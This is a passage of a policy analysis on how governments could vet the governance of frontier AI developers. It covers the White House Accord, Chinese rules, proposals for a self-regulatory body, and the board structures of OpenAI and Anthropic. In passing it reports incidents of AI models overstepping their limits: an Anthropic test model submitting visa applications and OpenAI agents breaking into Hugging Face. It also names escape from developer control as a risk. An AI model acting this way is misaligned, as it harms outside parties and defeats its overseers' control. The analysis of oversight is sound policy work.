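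The Accord is more specific about structure than either state law, neither of which requires a board committee or an external auditor. But it doesn't define "independent" for the auditor or the committee. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the Accord also sets no qualifications for auditors and gives the government no role in choosing or approving them. The company can pick and pay the auditor. It could also put a partner from its largest investor on the committee and still call the committee independent.

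The scope of the audit is unclear too. Under the Accord, the audit covers only whether controls are operating as intended, not how they are designed. If the company in the invented case had a written rule that the head of evaluations could discard any run she thought faulty, an auditor could truthfully report that the rule was operating as intended, even though the rule itself was the problem. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" adds to the uncertainty. An auditor usually examines a company's procedures, while an evaluator usually tests its models, so a company could hire one and leave the other's work undone.

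The internal team in the second layer both checks the controls and ensures that problems get fixed, two jobs that the three lines keep separate. It may therefore end up assessing its own fixes. The board committee also receives reports from internal auditors, but the Accord doesn't make clear whether these are the same people as the internal team.

The auditor's findings go to the board committee. The Accord doesn't require the company to publish them or send them to the government, and National Law Review points out that the Accord doesn't specify what the committee must do about a serious problem. A committee could read a report of a serious problem, ask the managers to look into it and let the launch go ahead without breaking the Accord.

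The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which might eventually settle some of these questions. But Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that meetings to agree on standards may raise antitrust concerns, and reports that plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over developers' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

### Whether anyone can enforce the Accord

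President Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force of its own. However, the companies made their promises in public, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against businesses that deceive the public. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the FTC could therefore punish a company that broke its promises. Cato, a think tank that generally opposes regulation, also sees an advantage in letting companies choose their own auditors, because this avoids the usual problems of government licensing. National Law Review sees the same feature as a threat to the system's credibility.

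The FTC argument is strongest when a promise is specific enough to be proved false. If a company announces that it has hired an external auditor but has not, the FTC has a simple case. It would struggle to prove that a company's controls were not "robust", or that a director with some past connection to the company was not independent. Vague terms therefore give companies more freedom and make enforcement harder.

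According to the text, it "may make sense" to turn the four layers into law over time. At the signing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

### What the Super Intelligence Force has done

On 4 October, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of federal officials who coordinate policy on AI, which his administration now calls "super intelligence". Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, Emil Michael of the defence department and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Ferguson's place on the Force could make it easier for the FTC to bring a case over a broken promise under the Accord, though it has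 not brought one.

*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October 2026, which started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI. Counted from the meeting, that period ends on 12 February 2027. The Force also asked the president's science advisers for a report on risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The last of these areas is the most likely to include questions about boards and auditors.

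Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the Accord, while Michael builds a system for developers to report breaches and other incidents to the government. That work followed a case in which an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force's leaders warned companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification". But participants in the October meeting discussed no new laws or rules, so the Accord gave companies no deadline for notifying anyone.

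The first dates for carrying out the Accord came on 3 December, when members of the Force met the signatories. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the White House's account. By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for putting controls in place. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

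The deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for settling the audit standards. An auditor could help to write better standards, but it would then be judging controls against standards it had helped to write. The White House also described the auditor's task as monitoring "model safety", whereas the Accord calls for an assessment of controls. The two descriptions would lead to different contracts, so a vetting body would need to read the contract before relying on an audit under the Accord.

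The dates make the promises easier to check. By February 2027 an outsider could ask each company to name its auditor and committee members and to share the minutes of the committee's first meeting, though the companies aren't obliged to answer.

### China's assessment before launch

Chinese rules require some generative AI providers to assess their safety staffing and internal organisation before launch. Under Article 17 of the 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, a provider must carry out a security assessment if its service can shape public opinion or mobilise the public. The government's 2018 rules on such assessments list what they must cover, starting with whether the provider has appointed a safety manager and content reviewers, or set up a safety-management body, suited to the service. For a new service, the provider must submit the assessment report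 to the local cyberspace authority and the police before launch.

A provider must also file details of its algorithm within ten working days of starting the service. In the filing, the provider is asked to name a person responsible for algorithm security and describe the team and internal rules for that work. In practice, the Cyberspace Administration of China also expects providers of large language models to register before they open to the public, and it publishes lists of those that have.

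Officials can therefore delay a launch, and the file they review includes information about the developer's safety organisation. They ask about it mainly to make sure someone will keep banned content off the service. The assessment doesn't test whether directors are independent or whether evaluators can overrule a product team. The 2023 measures also exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public, so a developer could train a dangerous model and run it internally without going through the procedure.

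### Disclosure, promise or prior approval

Most of the US state duties are about disclosure. Both California and New York require developers to publish frameworks, and New York also requires them to file ownership information. Officials can penalize developers for a missing or false document. California goes further by requiring companies to run a reporting channel and keep their directors informed. The Accord and the EU Code are both voluntary, but signatories use the Code to show compliance with a binding law, so ignoring it is riskier.

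None of these regimes requires approval of a developer's governance before training. China comes closest to requiring approval before release, although its officials look at only a narrow part of the company. New York requires a developer to submit a filing before it operates a model there, but the DFS doesn't have to decide whether the owners or managers are suitable.

Section 3 of the US executive order of 2 June 2026 sets up the voluntary scheme for early government access to models, which does not cover developers' boards or staff. Under its closing provision, nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new models (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

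The clause only stops officials from using that section of the order as the legal basis for a licence. Congress could still create one, which an executive order couldn't prevent anyway, and the clause doesn't cancel state laws. Illinois already requires safety audits, and California has created a process for validating AI auditors. Congress is also considering a bill with duties similar to the Accord's.

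## Choosing who vets, which developers and at what point

Before a government can examine any developer, it has to choose a vetting body, decide which companies that body covers, and pick the events that trigger a review. American proposals multiplied in the summer of 2026, after officials had intervened in two releases without any settled procedure. Claims Journal (2026) reported that in June the government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and that OpenAI made significant changes at officials' request before releasing its Sol model. Both companies called the interventions excessive. Most of the proposals that followed are for bodies that would test models, and the skills needed for that may not equip them to judge a board.

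### An existing agency or a new one

The obvious existing agency to do the vetting is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department that tests models and develops standards. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have put CAISI in charge of AI safety. CAISI would have licensed private organisations to assess how well large developers reduce catastrophic risks. The draft would also have raised CAISI's budget from $15 million a year to $100 million and let it pay technical experts more than ordinary civil servants, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* from Trahan's office.

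Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, puts a good AI engineer's pay at roughly $1 million a year, so CAISI's entire current budget would cover only fifteen of them.

Other agencies have their own drawbacks. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, suggested the Department of Energy as an alternative to Commerce because it has national laboratories, very large computers and experience with nuclear secrets. Thomas objects that the department lacks a regulatory culture. He thinks the SEC has unmatched experience of supervising self-regulatory organisations but lacks the expertise and security clearances to judge whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

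A new agency would start without these handicaps, but Congress would have to create it, which Thomas warns could take years. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants an agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration that could block a release from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett had said in May that nobody there wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs" (The Star, *No new bureaucracy to police AI products in the US, Hassett says*, 2026).

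These comparisons are mostly about who can test a model, but governance vetting also needs people who can interview directors, read board minutes and work out who can overrule whom. Bank examiners do this work routinely, unlike CAISI's engineers. The SEC's lack of weapons experts would matter much less for governance vetting, and New York's Department of Financial Services already vets the managers of banks. Vetting still requires technical knowledge, for example to judge an evaluation team's reasons for discarding twelve test runs. Britain requires two regulators to agree before a new bank opens. A similar split could work for AI, with financial examiners leading the interviews and CAISI staff checking the technical answers.

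### An industry-funded body under supervision

Thomas favours a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded body that writes and enforces binding rules under a government agency's supervision. He first proposed one in April 2026. Google and Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory DeepMind, published their own versions in June and July, but Thomas's is the most detailed.

Every US company that maintains a model trained with at least 10^26 computing operations would have to join the organization. A governing board would approve the rules and settle disputes. Independent governors, who have no material business relationship with a member company, would outnumber industry governors by two or three. FINRA's board, for comparison, has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. The member companies would elect the industry governors together instead of each appointing its own. This would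 make it harder for one company to push through a rule that mainly hurts its rivals. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them.

A candidate for an independent seat would need the votes of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independent governors, and the supervisor could veto the choice. Since there would be no independent governors at the start, Congress would have to name the first group in the statute or set up a committee to choose them.

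The supervisor would be a new agency within the Commerce Department, built around the part of CAISI that tests models. It would approve the self-regulatory organisation's budget and every rule, and decide which companies the system covers. Thomas expects that the organisation, left to itself, would write one set of rules that satisfied the law and then stop. The supervisor could therefore demand a rule on a given topic by a deadline, and write the rule itself if the response was inadequate. It could also punish the organisation for failing to enforce its rules.

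Enforcement staff, separate from the staff who design the tests, would audit how developers select data, train models and monitor them after release. If a company contested a finding, the two sides would first try to agree on a remedy. Formal rulings would be rare, and a company could appeal against one to the board, then the supervisor and finally a federal court. The organisation would impose lighter sanctions such as extra testing, and the supervisor would handle suspensions and large fines.

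The money would come from a levy on companies that provide computing power. Congress would set the levy's minimum and maximum rates as percentages of computing spending. Because these companies would pass the cost on to all their customers, no single developer would have much leverage over the budget. This works less well for a company like Google, which both rents out computing power and trains frontier models.

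Thomas concedes that Congress could give an ordinary agency the same advantages, including high pay, industry funding and faster rulemaking, but argues that it never has. The OCC is a partial counterexample because it charges fees to the banks it supervises and sets its own pay scales, but it must still follow the ordinary rulemaking procedure.

Other versions of the idea leave more undecided. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a board of independent directors and industry representatives, without specifying which group would have the majority, and lists Commerce, Treasury and Energy as possible supervisors. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, wants independent technical experts and open-source representatives on the board. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and passing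 would become compulsory once the tests had been shown to work. Claims Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a third version, in which the body would report to the SEC. The journal could not establish what the body would test, who would fund it or what the SEC would do.

Google's version would come closest to examining governance. Outside auditors would check each year whether a developer had followed its own published framework, which should cover internal oversight. The developer would also have to attest to this before releasing a materially new model. But Google wants auditors to work from predefined sets of documents, such as model cards, short published descriptions of a model and its test results. In the invented case, the model card would have reported the twenty-eight runs and left out the first twelve. Thomas's auditors would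 see more of the company's work, but he describes no review of its directors or owners. Hassabis mentions "vetting key personnel" only as something laboratories should be encouraged to do themselves.

Thomas, Google and Hassabis all pattern their proposals on FINRA but leave out its admission procedure, in which FINRA decides whether a firm and its people are fit to do business. A developer would instead join simply by building a large or capable enough model.

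### Capture and political pressure

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, accept the FINRA-style form but worry about who pays for it. Their article was published on the website of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank that takes no position on the matter. They compare evaluators funded by the developers they evaluate to credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 crisis. A majority of public governors may not be enough to prevent the same problem, because those governors can develop conflicts of interest over time.

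Nguyen and colleagues would therefore keep all industry money out of writing the standards. Developers could pay for shared testing tools, while institutions with a record of public-interest work, such as the research organisation RAND, would carry out the evaluations. Developers would also commit funding and model access together for several years, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either one. This separation is cleaner than Thomas's, but Nguyen and colleagues don't say who would pay for the standards. Congress is the most likely funder, and Thomas wants industry money because congressional funding is unstable.

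Thomas answers the charge of capture by arguing that developers will want their rivals scrutinised. Any given rule burdens some companies more than others, so at least one will usually gain from its enforcement. This is plausible for a rule about testing but less convincing for governance, because managers at every developer have reason to prefer shallow inquiries into their pay, investors and board minutes. The industry governors could also block any independent candidate who seemed likely to press for deeper inquiries.

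Steele (2026) accepts self-regulatory organisations as part of a broader framework of regulation, but not as a replacement for it. One way to apply this to governance vetting would be to let industry governors help write general criteria for boards and safety staff. They should not vote on individual developers or see their files, which would contain competitors' board papers. The public supervisor or a panel of independent governors would make those decisions.

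Public control brings the opposite danger. The Cato Institute argues that an agency with power over releases would punish companies that are out of political favour. It cites the export controls on Anthropic's models as a warning. Officials had published no standard for what made a model too dangerous, gave their evidence verbally, and lifted the controls after private talks. Cato dislikes any form of approval before release, but it considers this informal process worse in some ways than a formal one set up by Congress, which would at least require published reasons and allow appeals.

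Governance vetting may be easier to abuse than model testing, since an official with a grudge can more easily call a director insufficiently independent than invent a test result. Requiring the vetting body to make a written finding on each published standard, as FINRA must when it admits a firm, would make such abuse harder.

Thomas relies on the board for protection from the president. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will, but he couldn't remove the governors of a private organisation. The protection is incomplete, because the president would control the supervisor, which could veto governors and hold up the budget. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) sees this kind of independence as a constitutional defect in FINRA, which enforces federal law although none of its officers is appointed as the Constitution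 prescribes. Thomas would have the supervisor approve every rule and share the power to enforce them. That answers a related objection about handing government power to private bodies, but it may not answer the objection about appointments.

### Which developers to cover

Suppose there are three developers. Alder is a start-up whose investors have paid for one very large training run. Birch sells a smaller model that is as good as any at breaking into computer networks, because it has been trained further and reasons at length. Cedar has trained a very large model that only its own researchers use.

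Thomas would start with a single threshold of 10^26 training operations. Anthropic's framework of June 2026 adds a financial test, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), and would cover developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research spending exceeds $1 billion. The table uses 10^26 operations for "very large" too, which is an assumption. It also includes two thresholds from earlier sections: California's threshold for heavier duties, and the research spending that Ball and Ramakrishnan used as an illustration.

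| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations in largest training run | 2 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^26 |
| Yearly revenue, all from AI | $40 million | $3 billion | None |
| Yearly research spending | $700 million | $2 billion | $1.5 billion |
| **10^26 operations alone** | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| **Large model, plus $500 million of AI revenue or $1 billion of research** | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
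| **Large model, plus $500 million of revenue** | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| **$1 billion of research alone** | Not covered | Covered | Covered |

Birch is the most worrying omission because it has a dangerous model and billions in revenue, yet falls outside every threshold that includes training compute. Thomas would let the supervisor designate companies case by case, but he has in mind companies plainly structured to evade the rules, and Birch is not evading them.

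Hassabis would define frontier models by their benchmark scores, a definition that should include Birch if somebody runs the tests. His proposed body would choose the benchmarks, so the companies that fund it might influence which of their competitors it covers. Thomas gives that decision to the supervisor for this reason.

A vetting body could cover all three companies by including any developer that exceeds either the computing threshold or the research threshold, instead of requiring both. The cost would fall mainly on Alder, which has little revenue. Thomas argues that the cost of taking part is trivial next to the cost of frontier-scale computing, and that start-ups should be members so that they can vote on the rules. He is probably right about the cost, because a compliance department at $5 million a year would be less than 1 percent of Alder's research spending.

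Delay could hurt Alder more. If a first review took the 180 days that FINRA allows itself, an established rival could release two models in the meantime under a permission it already held. Hassabis's proposed exemption for start-ups wouldn't help, because it applies only to models behind the frontier. The vetting body could instead let Alder proceed under tight limits while it hired the rest of its safety staff, much as Britain does with new banks.

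A foreign developer's governance is harder to vet than its models. Thomas would bar cloud companies from offering a closed foreign model until his organisation had certified it, and would keep a public register of open models that had passed testing. An American body can test foreign models this way without the developer's help, but it can't make directors in another country attend an interview. It could, however, make their cooperation a condition of access to American clouds.

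### When to vet

Smith points out that a government can require a licence when a developer assembles its computers, when it trains a model or when it deploys one. Rules that apply only at deployment come too late if a rival state has already stolen the model from a badly secured data centre.

**Before a large training run**, there is no model to test, so security and governance are almost all that a vetting body can examine. It can find out whether anyone has the authority to stop the run and whether the company has checked the people who will have access to the model, but not how those people will behave when a launch date approaches. Some developers will never reach this checkpoint. Birch, for example, improved its model through many smaller rounds of training.

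A review **before internal use** would cover Cedar, which never releases anything. Thomas would require models to pass safety evaluations even if only the developer's own staff use them. But the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in training and evaluation, so a review just before internal use would have come too late.

**Before release**, inspectors can examine a complete record of which tests the staff ran, who objected and what the board read. In the invented case, they could have found the discarded runs. But they would have little time. Hassabis's proposal and the June executive order both allow up to 30 days, while the FDIC gives itself 120 days to assess a new bank's founders and plans. The main governance review would have to happen earlier, so that inspectors could use the 30 days to check what had changed and how staff had handled this particular model.

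After a **change of control**, the people the vetting body approved may no longer be in charge. Bank regulators and FINRA review changes of ownership, but the proposals from Thomas, Google and Hassabis don't make such changes a trigger for vetting. Ownership alone would be too narrow a test for AI. Smith recounts that in November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and that within days he had returned and five of the six directors had lost their seats, though nobody had bought the company. A better trigger would also include the departure of most of the board or most of the safety committee within a year.

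Developers need to be vetted more than once. The fullest review should come before a large training run, because a refusal would do the developer the least harm then. Shorter checks could follow before internal use and before release, with a new review after any change of control. Giving approvals a fixed expiry date would mean that companies like Birch, which never start a large run, are still reviewed.

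Most frontier developers already have models on the market, and a vetting body can't easily order them to stop offering them during its review. The Cato Institute notes that restrictions like those on Anthropic's models can disrupt businesses around the world that rely on those models. The body could instead give each existing developer temporary permission and a deadline for applying, and make its next large training run conditional on approval. Customers would keep the models they already use, and the body could still credibly refuse to approve the training run.

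Some of this could start before Congress acts. Thomas suggests that the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The agreement would be exempt from antitrust law, which would also ease the antitrust worry about the White House Accord. The government could then buy AI only from companies that met the resulting standards.

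### The bills before Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses and needs a sponsor to introduce it again, so the current texts are mostly starting points.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, building on their June draft. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). These developers would have to report incidents, assess safety continually and hire independent auditors. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

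Trahan has been rewriting the bill. The July version would stop states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, while the outline she published on 19 November would let stricter state laws stand. It would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the start of December, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Neither version would have an official approve a developer's governance. If auditors found a weak safety committee, the Secretary couldn't use the emergency power to fix it, because that alone would hardly count as an imminent catastrophe.

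Anthropic's draft bill, which the company has shared privately with members of Congress, also relies on disclosure and outside review. Developers would test models, publish safety plans and protect whistleblowers. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review "each developer and its models", in the words of Baker Botts. These reviews could cover governance if the final text provides for it.

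The power to stop a model is much narrower than in the FRONTIER Act. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing over $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model. These limits would protect developers from the kind of improvised intervention that Anthropic suffered in June. They would also leave the department with much less power than the agency Amodei described in July, which could have blocked a release itself.

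Only Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act would make a company's right to operate depend on how it is organised. She released it on 1 October as a framework, without full legislative text. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes its terms, which borrow from the system for national banks. Every AI company would need to obtain a charter and renew it every ten years. Each company's board would include a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. An independent chief safety officer would report to the board, and executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. High-risk systems would also need federal approval before release.

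The certifications are the most immediately useful part. In the invented case, the product executive would have had to swear to the company's compliance in the same quarter as the launch, so he would have had a personal reason to ask how the test had gone. He might also have avoided asking so that he could sign without knowing of any problems, unless the law required him to describe the checks he had relied on.

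The choice of vetting body is the framework's main weakness. A new National AI Charter Authority would approve companies worth less than $1 billion, but Congress would have to approve larger ones. Nearly every frontier developer is worth more than that, so politicians would vet the companies that matter most, instead of the specialist body. Ten years between reviews is also very long, since a board can turn over in a week. Reserving board seats for certain kinds of people doesn't ensure that they are competent or that the other directors listen to them. Because the framework doesn't define "AI company", a start-up far behind the frontier might need a charter, while Cedar, which sells nothing, might not.

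The framework would also have to overcome a poor record for ambitious bills. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers state legislation up to June 2026, found that the most demanding bills failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did became law.

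## Assessing the board and who controls it

Directors can stop a dangerous training run or release only if they have the legal power to do so, hear about the danger in time, and can withstand the consequences of acting. The main documents for establishing who holds the legal power are the charter the company files with the state, its bylaws, its shareholder agreements and, if it is publicly traded, its securities filings. To learn whether directors hear about dangers and act on them, an assessor has to read board minutes and interview people.

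### Four steps for an assessor

The assessor starts by mapping who can fill each board seat, who can remove the person in it, and who can change those rules. Removal deserves particular attention because directors have a reason to please anyone who can remove them at short notice. A list of owners isn't enough, since shares often carry unequal votes. The map should trace every line of control through any trusts and holding companies to a named person. It should also show who has leverage without votes, such as a cloud company that supplies most of the developer's computing power.

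The next step is to list the decisions that managers can't make without the board's approval. These usually include hiring the chief executive, selling the company and issuing new shares. At a frontier developer, the assessor should also check whether the board must approve training runs above a certain size, releases of new models, and changes to the safety framework. If the documents don't mention a decision, the chief executive normally makes it.

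The assessor then checks whether the safety committee can delay a training run or a release by its own vote, or can only advise. The committee should also be able to hire lawyers and technical advisers without asking managers, and to meet safety staff without managers present. In the hypothetical case of the discarded test runs, the directors read in a one-page summary that the model had passed. Their own adviser might have asked how many runs there had been, or an evaluator might have told them unprompted in a private meeting.

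Finally, the assessor reads the minutes, ideally covering at least two years and accompanied by the papers that directors received, to see whether the committee has ever changed a decision. If a committee approved all twenty releases it considered, the directors may have approved them without scrutiny, or the committee may have influenced proposals before they reached a vote. For example, earlier drafts might show that managers withdrew three other proposals after the committee's adviser questioned them, in which case the committee changed three outcomes without voting no. Minutes are often terse, and lawyers edit them with future lawsuits in mind, so the assessor should compare them with interviews and emails.

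### Criteria from bank supervision and stock exchanges

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015) defines an independent director as one who has no management role and is under no undue influence, internal or external, political or from owners. Under the principles, the largest banks should have a risk committee separate from the audit committee. Most of its members should be independent, and some should have experience of managing risk. Its chair should be an independent director who chairs neither the board nor any other committee. The chief risk officer should be able to meet the committee without executive directors present. The board should record its decisions and any dissenting opinions, and show those records to the supervisor on request.

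American stock exchanges use more mechanical tests. Under Nasdaq's Rule 5605, most of a listed company's directors must be independent, and the independent directors must meet regularly without managers. A director fails the test if, for example, the company employed them in the past three years, or paid them more than $120,000 in any twelve months of that period for something other than board service. Anyone can check these facts, but the tests leave a lot out. For instance, owning shares does not by itself disqualify a director, so a partner at a large investor may count as independent.

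The audit committee faces stricter rules and has more power. Nasdaq requires at least three members, all of them independent. The SEC's Rule 10A-3 bars members from taking any consulting or advisory fees from the company. The committee hires and oversees the external auditor, engages its own advisers at the company's expense, and sets up a channel for anonymous staff complaints about accounting. A vetting body could apply nearly all of these provisions to safety committees, but it would have to add the power to stop a release, because listing rules don't give any committee authority over products.

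The exchanges also exempt "controlled companies", in which one person or group holds more than half of the votes for directors, from needing a majority of independent directors on the board. These companies still need an independent audit committee. The exemption makes some sense in rules meant to protect investors, who can see who controls the company before they buy. It makes less sense for frontier AI, since the public bears much of the risk and never chose the controlling shareholder.

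### OpenAI's board in November 2023

In 2023 OpenAI's directors had about as much legal power as a board can have. They ran a nonprofit that controlled the commercial company, and no shareholder could vote them out. Microsoft had committed around $13 billion but had no board seat. The directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. He was back four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public*.

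Most of the pressure came from people without a vote on the board. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many had also been about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put that deal in doubt. The directors still had the legal right to keep him out, but if they had used it, nearly all the staff might have left.

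A review by the law firm WilmerHale found that OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about safety. The episode therefore did not test whether a board can block a dangerous model. Blocking one release would probably provoke less resistance than removing a popular chief executive, so directors might find that power easier to use. The review also found that the board acted quickly, did not warn major stakeholders and did not expect to destabilise the company. Better preparation might have helped, and so might better information. Helen Toner, a director who voted for the dismissal, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

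An assessor can look for the same weaknesses before a crisis by asking the directors who would run the company the morning after they dismissed the chief executive, what they would tell the staff, and which contracts would let an investor or cloud supplier pull out. The directors should also have a plan for halting a release that a large customer is waiting for. If they have no answers, the assessor should give less weight to the powers in their charter.

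### The conditions on OpenAI since October 2025

In an October 2025 restructuring, OpenAI's commercial arm became a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and a stake of about 26 percent. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, agreed on certain conditions not to object. The memorandum OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) describes most of these conditions.

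Under the memorandum, the foundation's board alone appoints the commercial company's directors, and it can remove them. The company also needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, agree to a sale of the company, or give other shares a vote on directors.

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation. It can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even when a model meets the company's own risk thresholds. On safety and security, the commercial directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, whereas directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation would balance the two. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise opposition to the restructuring, calls these two provisions "silver linings" in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*.

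The memorandum is less clear about who makes the decision in practice. Under it, the committee is to have "an effective approval right" over the company's safety actions, to be set out in a separate contract. But under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, according to Stokel-Walker. An assessor would need to read the contract to find out whether a release must wait for the committee's approval or goes ahead unless the committee steps in. The California Attorney General was due to receive a copy.

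Other gaps concern training, advisers and staff. The memorandum mentions halting a release but not a training run, although the committee's oversight of safety practices in "model development" could be read to cover training runs. The foundation can use the company's employees and resources free of charge, and its board makes the final decision on what it reasonably needs. This might let it pay for independent advisers. The memorandum doesn't guarantee safety staff a private meeting with the committee.

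The foundation's independence is weaker than its legal powers, because many of its directors also sit on the company's board. Delaware required at least two foundation directors, including the safety committee's chair, to be off the company's board within a year (Delaware News, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). The chair, Zico Kolter, was already not on it. Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board in September 2026, about a month before the deadline, and is only an observer on the company's board. Directors who serve on both boards must take yearly training on their duty to the mission, but the company's chief compliance officer helps give it. The company's board also decides which of its own members are independent.

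Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control of OpenAI is "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. KPBS (2025) reported that OpenAI did not respond when CalMatters, a news organisation, asked for details of how it would protect the foundation's independence. Only the committee's minutes could show whether Weissman is right. An assessor could start with the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face, and check when the committee heard about it and what the committee required.

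The attorneys general came close to governance vetting when they examined OpenAI's structure before a major transaction, demanded changes, and kept some oversight afterwards. California must receive 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to a change of control or gives up its sole right to appoint directors, and the state can hire experts at the foundation's expense to review the plan. This gives the state time to go to court but not a veto. The conditions could weaken, since both parties can agree to end the memorandum. A commentator quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to modify the agreement to get a better price when it sells shares to the public. The states' leverage came from charity law, so they couldn't have imposed similar terms on a developer that had never been a nonprofit.

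### Anthropic's trust and founders

Anthropic began trading on the stock market on 19 November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed beforehand, describes how control is split between the company's seven founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A single special share gives the founders 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters. The Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, holds a separate class of shares and elects and removes a majority of the directors.

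The trust's majority on Anthropic's seven-seat board depends on a director it cannot appoint alone. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust alone elects three directors, and the other shareholders, led by the founders, elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic's president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee. Nasdaq would normally require independent directors to handle nominations, but Anthropic qualifies for the controlled-company exemption because the trust elects most of the board.

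Suppose the trust wants to halt a release and the founders don't. The trust can't dismiss the chief executive itself and has to act through the directors it elects, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* Its three directors would need the seventh director's vote to outvote the founders' three. If the seventh seat were empty, the board could split evenly. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), says the chief executive could break a tie under the charter in force before the share sale. One of the trust's four seats was vacant at the time, after a resignation in May. An assessor should check whether the current charter keeps the tie-break and how long the trust has to fill a vacancy.

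When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the 2026 filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If the company that holds the founders' share has fewer than three founders left in it for 90 days in a row, the share is cancelled after a 450-day transition, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on, though he thinks it looks more like a good general governance body than one focused on AI safety.

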